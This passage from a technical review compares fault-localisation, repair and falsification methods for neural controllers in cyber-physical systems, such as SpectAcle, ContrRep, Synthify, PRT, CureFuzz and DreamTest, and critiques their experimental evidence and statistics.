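Lyu and colleagues tested SpectAcle on 6,067 controllers with between one and five altered weights. Using the weighted version, the second-smallest of five settings for k and the best suspicion formula, SpectAcle listed up to 20% of the weights as suspicious. These lists contained an average of 31% of the altered weights, about three times as many as random lists. The share ranged from 15% for one cruise controller to 61% for the larger condenser network, on which TACTICAL's best overall criterion had done no better than chance. The two methods' results are not directly comparable, because SpectAcle looks for weights instead of neurons and the experiments used different faults.

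Nearly all the weights in these lists were still fault-free. For a cruise controller with 450 weights, a list of 20% of them contains 90, and at most five can be faulty. Averaged over list lengths, 96.8% of the weights SpectAcle listed for this controller and the safe-distance requirement were not faulty, compared with 97.2% for random lists and 86.0% for a perfect ranking. An engineer could not check such a list by hand, but a repair program can adjust dozens of weights at once.

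Tarantula was the best of seven formulas for TACTICAL but the worst of five for SpectAcle, where Kulczynski2 did best. Tarantula favors rare activity, which may explain the difference. It gives the maximum score to a weight that ranks in the top k for just one moment of a failing drive and never in a passing one. An engineer who adopts a new way of counting activity would therefore need to compare the formulas again.

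The calculation is cheap. Running 100 tests took 312 seconds on average, and scoring the weights took another 231 seconds.

### Repairing the flagged neurons

If the listed neurons caused the violations, changing their weights should remove them. *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ContrRep, a program that searches for such changes. It keeps a population of candidate controllers that differ only in the suspicious weights, and creates new candidates by differential evolution, which adds the difference between two candidates to a third. It simulates each candidate on a set of tests and favours those that pass the most.

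In the TACTICAL experiment, Lyu and colleagues used ContrRep to repair 18 faulty controllers. Twelve had injected faults, and six were faulty because of poor training. The controllers passed between 12% and 89% of their tests before the repair, and all 18 passed every test afterwards.

This figure comes from the same tests that ContrRep used to select controllers by pass rate during the repair, and Lyu and colleagues report no results on new tests. The repaired controllers may therefore fit these tests and still fail others. If a controller passed 100 new random tests, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3% of such drives. Passing 100 tests used for the repair would not support any such conclusion.

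The experiment also didn't test whether repairing randomly chosen neurons works as well. ContrRep can change every incoming weight of a listed neuron, so five neurons in a network with layers of 15 give it 75 weights to adjust. With that many, it might have reached 100% by changing neurons that weren't at fault to compensate for the faulty ones.

Lyu and colleagues' 2024 experiment suggests that such compensation is possible. They altered ten weights in each of four controllers and gave ContrRep either only those ten or those ten plus a few unaltered ones. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over ten runs.

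| Controller | Before repair | Ten altered weights | Plus two innocent weights | Plus four innocent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 × 15 | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise, 3 × 30 | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel, 3 × 15 | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel, 4 × 15 | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

For two of the controllers, a less accurate list led to a better repair. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to ContrRep using a larger population when it has more weights to adjust. Whatever the reason, a successful repair is weak evidence that the list was accurate. Even with an accurate list, ContrRep often could not have restored the original weights in this experiment, because it could at most halve or double each weight and could not change its sign.

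Repairs can also make a controller fail tests it used to pass. ContrRep caused failures in fewer than 1% of the cruise controllers' previously passing tests, but in up to 36% of the larger fuel controller's.

SpectAcle's repairs brought eleven of twelve controllers to 100% and raised the last from 53% to 82%, again on the tests used for the repair. Lyu and colleagues also chose, for each controller, the shortest of SpectAcle's lists that contained every altered weight. An engineer with a real fault could not make this choice, because it requires knowing which weights are faulty.

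A full search with 50 candidates, 50 generations and 100 tests needs 250,000 simulations, which would take about nine days at the average speed in the SpectAcle experiment. If a candidate still fails a test that the faulty controller nearly passed, a faster version of ContrRep skips the harder tests and counts them as failed. This reduced the number of simulations to between 16% and 57% of the original number, but usually lowered the pass rate.

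#### Repair without suspicion scores

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026) presents another repair method, ReachECO, which calculates the set of states the closed loop could reach and changes the controller where this set becomes unsafe. A successful repair comes with a formal guarantee for the model of the system, which a pass rate cannot provide. However, an unsafe controller may need many such changes, and systems with many state variables remain difficult.

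In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read and rewrite the weights of a 253-parameter network that steers a tractor. The network was trained on a vehicle with faster steering and had to work on one with slower steering. Without simulations, Claude's repairs succeeded only occasionally. With 25 simulated evaluations, each model produced a working controller in a single session, and these controllers later steered the real tractor.

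One model edited the existing network, while the other replaced it. Replacing the network can solve the problem without identifying the weights that caused it. Oksanen also cites Liu and Yang, who found that GPT-6 Astra could reliably read a network of 353 weights but had more difficulty with one of 3,457.

### Suspicion and cause

A suspicion score measures correlation, and a neuron can be active in failing tests without being at fault. For example, a neuron in the cruise controller may correctly make the car brake when the lead car slows down sharply. Sharp braking by the lead car activates this neuron and also makes a violation more likely. If the neuron is active in 36 of 40 failing tests and 18 of 60 passing ones, its Tarantula score is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. It then ranks above the neuron with a score of 0.69, even if that neuron is faulty.

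The scores also miss neurons that fail by staying inactive. If a damaged braking neuron is active in 4 of 40 failing tests and 30 of 60 passing ones, its score is only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to include inactivity in future work.

Falsification can make the first problem worse. In the experiments, passing and failing tests came from the same random sample. When a controller rarely fails, most of the failing tests will come from a search and may share a pattern, such as two phases of hard braking. Neurons that respond to this pattern will look suspicious even if they are not faulty. Comparing each failing test with a very similar passing one would reduce this effect. Lyu and colleagues report that Bartocci and others have developed a search for such pairs in conventional Simulink models.

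A tester has to intervene to establish a cause. Lyu and colleagues refer to Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which requires, among other conditions, that the violation would not have happened without the suspected cause if everything else had stayed the same. To test this for a command, the tester would have to override the controller at that moment and rerun the drive, which Lyu and colleagues leave to future work.

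A tester could apply the same test to a neuron by rerunning a failing drive while holding the neuron's output at the value it usually has in passing drives. If the violation disappeared, the neuron's activity contributed to it. This would not prove that the neuron's weights are wrong, because changing its output might also compensate for a fault elsewhere.

#### Injected and natural faults

Experimenters know where an injected fault is, but injected faults may be easier to locate than natural ones. Changing one weight at random leaves the rest of a well-trained network intact. Poor training can leave many weights slightly wrong, in which case there may be no small group of faulty neurons to find. The six badly trained controllers in the TACTICAL experiment have the only natural faults in these studies. Nobody knows which of their neurons were faulty, so repair was the only way to check the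 lists.

The damaged controllers also failed at least 10% of their random tests, so the experiments do not show how well the scores work when every failing test comes from a search.

All these networks are small. The largest has three hidden layers of 30 neurons and 1,800 weights, counting only the connections between those layers (2 × 30 × 30). The weight counts of the other feedforward controllers follow the same rule. The experiments on these networks therefore do not show whether the methods can find a fault in the connections that bring in the sensor readings or produce the command.

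### From suspicion scores to new tests

Eniser and colleagues used suspicion scores to create new tests for image classifiers. They took images that a network classified correctly and used gradients to change the pixels slightly, so that the most suspicious neurons became more active. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons.

Three networks that recognise handwritten digits were tested on images changed to raise the activations of ten neurons at a time. The networks classified between 13% and 40% of these images correctly when the neurons were suspicious, compared with 75% to 87% when they were random. Results were mixed for networks that classify small photographs. One network's accuracy fell to 20% with ten neurons chosen by the Tarantula formula, compared with 79% for random neurons, but another formula, D*, was no better than random selection on these networks.

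The control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, especially for digits. But Eniser and colleagues did not compare their method with directly following the gradient of the classification error, so it is unclear whether suspicion scores help find errors that a simpler method would miss. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the scores from single neurons to pathways through several layers.

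Nobody appears to have used suspicion scores to choose tests for a controller in closed loop. TACTICAL and SpectAcle use them only to select what to repair. A falsification tool could prioritize test inputs that activate suspicious neurons, much as FalsifAI queues inputs that activate new ones. It would need some violations to calculate the scores, so the scores could help find further failures but not the first. The tool might also keep finding failures that resemble the known ones, since the scores come from the neurons active in those.

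## Comparison with black-box testing

A black-box tester cannot follow a gradient through the controller, prefer tests that activate new neurons, or work out which weights to repair. But the tester needs no access to the network's internals, no logging code and no activation thresholds, and can use the same tool on neural and conventional controllers.

How much a tester loses by treating the controller as a black box depends on which signal is unavailable. If the controller has no memory and the tester can see its sensor readings, activations add no new information about a drive, although they may be easier to search with. A gradient does add information, because a recording of one drive does not show how a different test input would have changed the drive.

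### The expected time to a violation

A guided search spends extra time on each test in the hope that more tests will find a violation. If a test takes time t and has an independent chance p of finding a violation, the search needs 1/p tests on average:

> expected time to a violation = t ÷ p

In an invented example, a simulation takes 10 seconds and each test in a black-box search has a 0.2% chance of finding a violation, so the expected time to find one is 10 ÷ 0.002 = 5,000 seconds. If recording and analysing activations to guide the search adds 5% to each test's time and raises the chance to 0.5%, the expected time falls to 10.5 ÷ 0.005 = 2,100 seconds. If the simulation instead takes 0.1 seconds and the analysis adds 0.2 seconds, the expected times at the same chances are 0.1 ÷ 0.002 = 50 seconds for the black-box search and 0.3 ÷ 0.005 = 60 seconds for the guided one.

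Guidance therefore saves time only if it multiplies the chance of a violation by more than it multiplies the time per test. In the example, the chance rises by a factor of 2.5, so the analysis may take up to 1.5 times as long as the simulation. Checking activation criteria for a 40-neuron controller should easily stay below this limit. Computing gradients takes longer. In the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, it made a simulation take up to 2.4 times as long, so in the slowest case gradients would have to raise the chance of a violation by at least that factor.

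The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of finding a violation, but that chance may rise in a search that learns from earlier tests and may be almost zero in one stuck in a local minimum. Some methods also need a one-off preparation time C, for example to train a surrogate. The expected time to find n violations is then C + n × t ÷ p, so preparation matters less to a tester who wants many violations.

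### Making each test cheaper

A large network can take longer to run than the plant it controls. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured this on a simulated self-driving car. When they tested it with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, running the controller took 79% of the time and simulating the car took 14%. Their own tool, Synthify, replaces the controller with a much simpler program during the search:

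1. Write each command as a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, and adjust the weights until the commands resemble the neural controller's. For the car, this gave steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272.
2. Choose one part of the requirement, such as staying within 2 metres to the left of the centre line. In 90% of cases the choice is random, and otherwise it is the part with the lowest robustness so far.
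3. Search for a violation of this part by simulated annealing, with the program in the controller's place.
4. Repeat any violation with the neural controller. If it disappears, use that test input to adjust the weights.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems whose controllers had 440 to 1,200 neurons and were trained with reinforcement learning. They left out seven other systems because earlier experiments had found no violations in them. They ran 50 searches per system with each tool and repeated the whole experiment ten times. All of Synthify's searches found a violation, compared with 54.5% of PSY-TaLiRo's. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96% of its searches on four systems, in 42% on a platoon of four cars, and in none on the other three.

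The table gives the average time per violation for the five systems on which both tools succeeded.

| System | PSY-TaLiRo | Synthify |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Quadcopter | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Self-driving car | 15.4 s | 5.5 s |
| Platoon of four cars | 129.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Oscillator | 6.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Average | 33.2 s | 2.6 s |

Shi and colleagues describe Synthify as 12.8 times faster, which is the ratio of the two averages. Without the platoon, the averages are 9.2 and 3.0 seconds, a ratio of about 3. The times also cannot include the time needed to build the program, which averages 9.1 seconds. A tester who needs just one violation of the cart-and-pole system might therefore find it sooner with PSY-TaLiRo.

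When Shi and colleagues removed the linear program and ran the same number of searches with the neural controller itself, the success rate fell to 51.7%, so speed does not explain why more of Synthify's searches succeeded. Violations may be easier to find with the program, and most of those found also occurred with the neural controller. On average, only about two per system did not, although the program's commands differed from the controller's by 19% of their range. This suggests that many of the violations depend little on the details of the network, in which case information about individual neurons would not help much in finding them.

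Another way to save time is to reuse parts of earlier simulations. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) do this in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* with a method they call meta-planning. Their test input describes the system's surroundings. In their experiment, a neural controller steers a car along a winding track using laser-scanner images, and the tester looks for positions of three round obstacles that make the car crash.

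The search builds a tree in which each node holds one arrangement of obstacles and the complete drive it produced. To add a node, the program picks an existing one, moves some of its obstacles and simulates the new drive. It can favour nodes in which the car nearly crashed, or nodes that lead towards unexplored arrangements.

A moved obstacle cannot affect the car before the scanner detects it, so the program simulates only from that moment. The car travels about 14 units before it reaches the end zone, and the scanner has a range of 2 units. If the program slightly moves an obstacle near position 12, it can reuse roughly the first two-thirds of the old drive and simulate only the remaining third.

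Elimelech and colleagues ran five versions of meta-planning 20 times each and compared them with random sampling, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results to choose the next test. Meta-planning needed the fewest runs of the controller to find a crash. The experiment covers one car, one track and one controller. They chose not to use information from monitoring the network, which they regard as expert knowledge. But their way of saving time would work with such information too, because the controller's activations also stay the same until the car detects the change.

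### Making each test more likely to fail

A tester may know which situations are difficult without knowing anything about the network. *Prior Random Testing* (PRT) uses this knowledge. For each number in the test input, an engineer names the values that should make the task hardest, such as the highest starting speed for a cart that balances a pole. PRT then spreads its tests as evenly as possible, starting near these values.

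PRT places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier test. If the earlier tests have the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a test at 0.5 would be 0.2 away from its nearest neighbours and one at 1 would be 0.3 away, so PRT chooses 1. When a test has several numbers, PRT chooses them one at a time and compares the new test only with earlier tests that are close in the numbers already chosen. Because this procedure favours the ends of the range, PRT shifts the values when the hardest situation lies in the middle.

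*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested PRT on four controllers that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the number of tests and the time until the first failure, averaged over 20 runs. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are black-box tools that create new tests by changing earlier ones, favouring tests with low rewards or unfamiliar states.

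| Method | Cart and pole | Moon lander | Valley car | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 tests, 1.9 s | 70 tests, 1.6 s | 444 tests, 2.2 s | 525 tests, 166 s |
| Random testing | 492 tests, 15 s | 533 tests, 13 s | 2,177 tests, 10 s | 1,261 tests, 393 s |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 tests, 466 s | 616 tests, 93 s | 96 tests, 4.7 s | 1,268 tests, 400 s |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 tests, 68 s | 614 tests, 15 s | 1,502 tests, 8.4 s | 1,117 tests, 352 s |

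PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing, which supports the claim by Lin and colleagues that it needs less than half as many. On the walking robot, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

On the valley car, MDPFuzz needed less than a quarter as many tests as PRT but took twice as long overall, because each test took about 49 milliseconds with MDPFuzz and 5 with PRT. Nearly all of PRT's 5 milliseconds was simulation. If a simulation took more than about 12 milliseconds, MDPFuzz would be faster overall. However, this comparison leaves out the 2,000 passing tests that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz received before the count began. On the walking robot, MDPFuzz's measure of unfamiliarity would have taken about 553 seconds per test, so Lin and colleagues switched it off.

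It is unclear how much of PRT's advantage comes from the engineer's knowledge and how much from spreading the tests evenly. For the valley car, the failures started slightly to the right of where the engineer expected, but PRT still needed 80% fewer tests than random testing. Testing a version of PRT without a preferred region would have separated the two effects.

Random testing beat MDPFuzz and CureFuzz on the cart and pole. Every passing test there earns the same reward, so rewards cannot guide a search until it has found a failure. STL robustness would avoid this problem because it can measure how close the pole came to its angle limit. The result is therefore stronger evidence against searching by reward than against falsification tools that minimise robustness.

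#### Curiosity without access to neurons

CureFuzz, described in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, favours new behaviour, as activation coverage does, but measures it in the states of the simulated world. It uses two small networks of its own. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for every state that occurs in a test. The prediction error is small for states that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar states, so the average error over a simulation measures its novelty. CureFuzz then prioritises changing tests that had high novelty, low reward, or an outcome sensitive to tiny changes in the starting state.

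The next table gives the average number of crashes that each tool found in 12 hours.

| Controller | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reinforcement learning | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| Car, imitation learning | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Three cooperating agents | 52 | 29 | 85 |
| Two-legged walker | 126 | 367 | 658 |

Curiosity multiplied the number of crashes by 1.8 to 6.4. This is stronger evidence for using novelty than most studies of neuron coverage provide, because removing one component isolates its effect. It also weakens the case for recording neurons, since the benefit came from the simulated states alone. The analysis took at most 0.011 seconds per test.

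These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, in which CureFuzz was often no better than random testing. The two experiments measure different things, and a search can be slow to find its first failure but still find many afterwards. The curiosity experiment also did not include random testing, so it does not show whether CureFuzz would have beaten it on these five controllers.

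#### Learning from the training log

Reinforcement learning may run a controller through thousands of simulations, and the controller fails in some of them before testing begins. The training program often records these runs. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses their starting conditions and outcomes to train a classifier that predicts failure from the starting conditions. It then searches for conditions with a high predicted chance of failure and simulates only those.

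Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present DreamTest as a successor that also learns what happens between the start and the end of a run. It trains a model on the controller's observations, actions and rewards at every time step. Given new starting conditions, the model alternately predicts an action and the next state until the imagined run ends.

At each step, the model also estimates the chance that the run ends there and the chance that this ending is a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two, adds up the products over the run, and averages the sums over several imagined runs. For example, if a run has a 20% chance of ending at step 1, where the chance of failure is 90%, and otherwise ends at step 2, where the chance of failure is 10%, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

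Xu and colleagues used each method to choose 50 tests for simulation and counted the failures that were not already in the training log. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and driving a car with a camera.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Camera car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.5 | at most 4 | under 1 |
| INDAGO's classifier with its usual search | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
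| One DreamTest model with the same search | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Best older surrogate, ten models, best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Ten DreamTest models, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Both approaches found many more failures than random testing, but DreamTest's advantage over INDAGO is less consistent. With one model and INDAGO's usual search, which starts from recorded failures and follows the classifier's gradient, DreamTest did better only on parking. With ten models and the best search for each method, DreamTest found 22% to 79% more failures than the best older surrogate, although the difference on the humanoid task was not statistically significant.

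Predicting the whole run mattered most for the camera car. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from the starting conditions, the score for ranking failures ahead of other runs fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The score barely changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

Training one DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes for parking and an hour for the camera car. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many failures the tester wants. Random testing found one new parking failure per 100 simulations. If each simulation took 10 seconds, random testing would find its first failure after about 17 minutes and 14.5 failures after about four hours. Training ten DreamTest models one after another and running the search would also take about four hours. Further searches would take an hour or less each, so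 DreamTest would save time only if the tester ran more searches and they kept finding new failures.

### How much the black-box methods read

None of these methods reads the controller's activations, weights or gradients, but most need more than the test input and the result.

| Method | Additional information |
|---|---|
| Synthify | The controller's commands, and a closed loop in which the tester can replace the controller |
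| Meta-planning | The sensor observations, to find out when the car detects a change |
| PRT | An engineer's judgement of which situations are hardest |
| CureFuzz | The states and rewards during each simulation |
| INDAGO | The starting conditions and outcome of each training run |
| DreamTest | The same, plus the observations, actions and rewards at every training step |

By a strict definition, Synthify and DreamTest are grey-box methods because both use the controller's outputs. DreamTest learns to imitate the controller from its recorded actions and does not run the controller when scoring a new test. The imitation explains 64% of the variation in the camera-car controller's actions and about 80% for the other two controllers.

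The training log also comes from a controller that was still changing. When Xu and colleagues repeated recorded runs with the finished controllers, the outcome changed in 2% of cases for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for the camera car. A tester who uses such a log therefore has to confirm every predicted failure in simulation, as DreamTest does.

### Neural controllers in tool comparisons

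Song and others were among the first to use general falsification tools to test systems with AI controllers. In 2022, they tried S-TaLiRo and Breach and found that both needed improvement, according to Shi and colleagues.

The yearly ARCH competition offers a more current comparison, although neural controllers are a small part of it. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes seven engineering models, but only two have neural controllers, one of a magnet held above a coil and the other of the steam condenser. The organisers also added five automatically generated models because the field has too few benchmarks. Each team runs its own tool, and the organisers then check that the submitted test inputs break the requirement.

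Three of the six tools treat the whole system as a black box and build a surrogate of it. ARIsTEO fits a mathematical model to recorded inputs and outputs, FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine, and FlexiFal trains a neural network or a decision tree. Another tool, ATheNA, lets an engineer add a handwritten score to the robustness. For the main magnet requirement, the handwritten score counted for 80% of the total and favoured a low reference position at 20 seconds. The engineers had studied the model to write this score, so a good result for ATheNA would partly reflect their knowledge of the system.

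Results on the two neural benchmarks give different impressions of how well black-box testing works. On the magnet, FalConN found violations after a few experiments without any information about the controller's neurons. No tool that reported results on the condenser in 2026 falsified its requirement, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos had done so by adding gradient steps to a global search.

The comparison on the condenser is not quite fair. Under the constrained rules of the 2025 competition, the steam flow had to stay constant within each of 20 segments of 1.75 seconds, whereas Yaghoubi and Fainekos could change it at every moment. The other version of the rules allowed more freedom, but a tool still has to describe the signal with a manageable number of values. The tools may therefore have missed violations partly because of the signals they could produce, and not only because they lacked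 gradients.

### Access, portability and network size

A company that buys a controller may receive it as a compiled program or have access to it only through the supplier's service. Shi and colleagues and *Curiosity-Driven Testing* both give this as a reason for black-box testing. The tester can still run PRT or CureFuzz, and can use Synthify if the controller's commands are visible. INDAGO and DreamTest would be harder to use, because the supplier is unlikely to share its training log. A team that trained the controller itself has all of this information, so confidentiality is no reason for it to ignore the activations.

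Black-box tools are also easier to move between architectures. CureFuzz tested controllers trained by supervised learning, imitation learning, and reinforcement learning with one or several agents, whereas STARLA needs a network that outputs action values. Activation criteria apply to most networks, but their settings may not carry over from one network to another, and testers must decide which values to record if the network has memory.

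Incompatible software can make even a general method hard to apply. Shi and colleagues left out Breach, ForeSee, Mosaic and several other tools because those tools use MATLAB or other languages, while the eight test systems run in Python. Testers who want to record activations have a similar problem if the controller runs inside a simulator that does not export them.

Recording activations can be practical even for larger networks. Shi and colleagues also tested three controllers with 2,900 neurons each. Recording every activation in one of these for 200 time steps would produce about 5 megabytes per simulation, which is easy to store. A larger network takes longer to run, but this slows every method that simulates the real controller, whether or not it records activations.

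A larger network does not always make black-box search harder. When Shi and colleagues replaced the controllers with larger ones, PSY-TaLiRo's success rate fell from 99.8% to 17.6% for the cart-and-pole but rose from 96.2% to 100% for the self-driving car. The larger controllers may have learned to behave differently from the smaller ones. Synthify found a violation in every search on all three larger controllers, but it is limited by the number of inputs. It would need a weight for every pixel of a camera image, and Shi and colleagues expect the search for suitable weights to become difficult.

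### Missing head-to-head tests

None of the experiments on Synthify, meta-planning, PRT, CureFuzz or DreamTest includes a search guided by the controller's activations or gradients. Both FalsifAI and Synthify beat a tool from the S-TaLiRo family, but on different systems and with different budgets, so their margins do not show which of the two is better.

The result can depend on how the budget is measured. On the valley car, MDPFuzz wins on number of simulations but loses on time, and it loses on both once its 2,000 preparatory tests are included. A fair comparison would report both the number of simulations and the total time, including those used to train surrogates, collect data and choose settings. Every method would need the same controllers, requirements and permitted signals. If one method can use an engineer's knowledge of difficult situations, the others should start from the same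 situations.

Such a comparison would also need more repetitions than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 90 runs of each method. The experiments on FalsifAI used 30, and those on PRT used 20. Ninety runs are practical for the small controllers in this field. At 10 seconds per simulation and 300 simulations per run, they would take 75 hours on one processor, or under five hours on 16.
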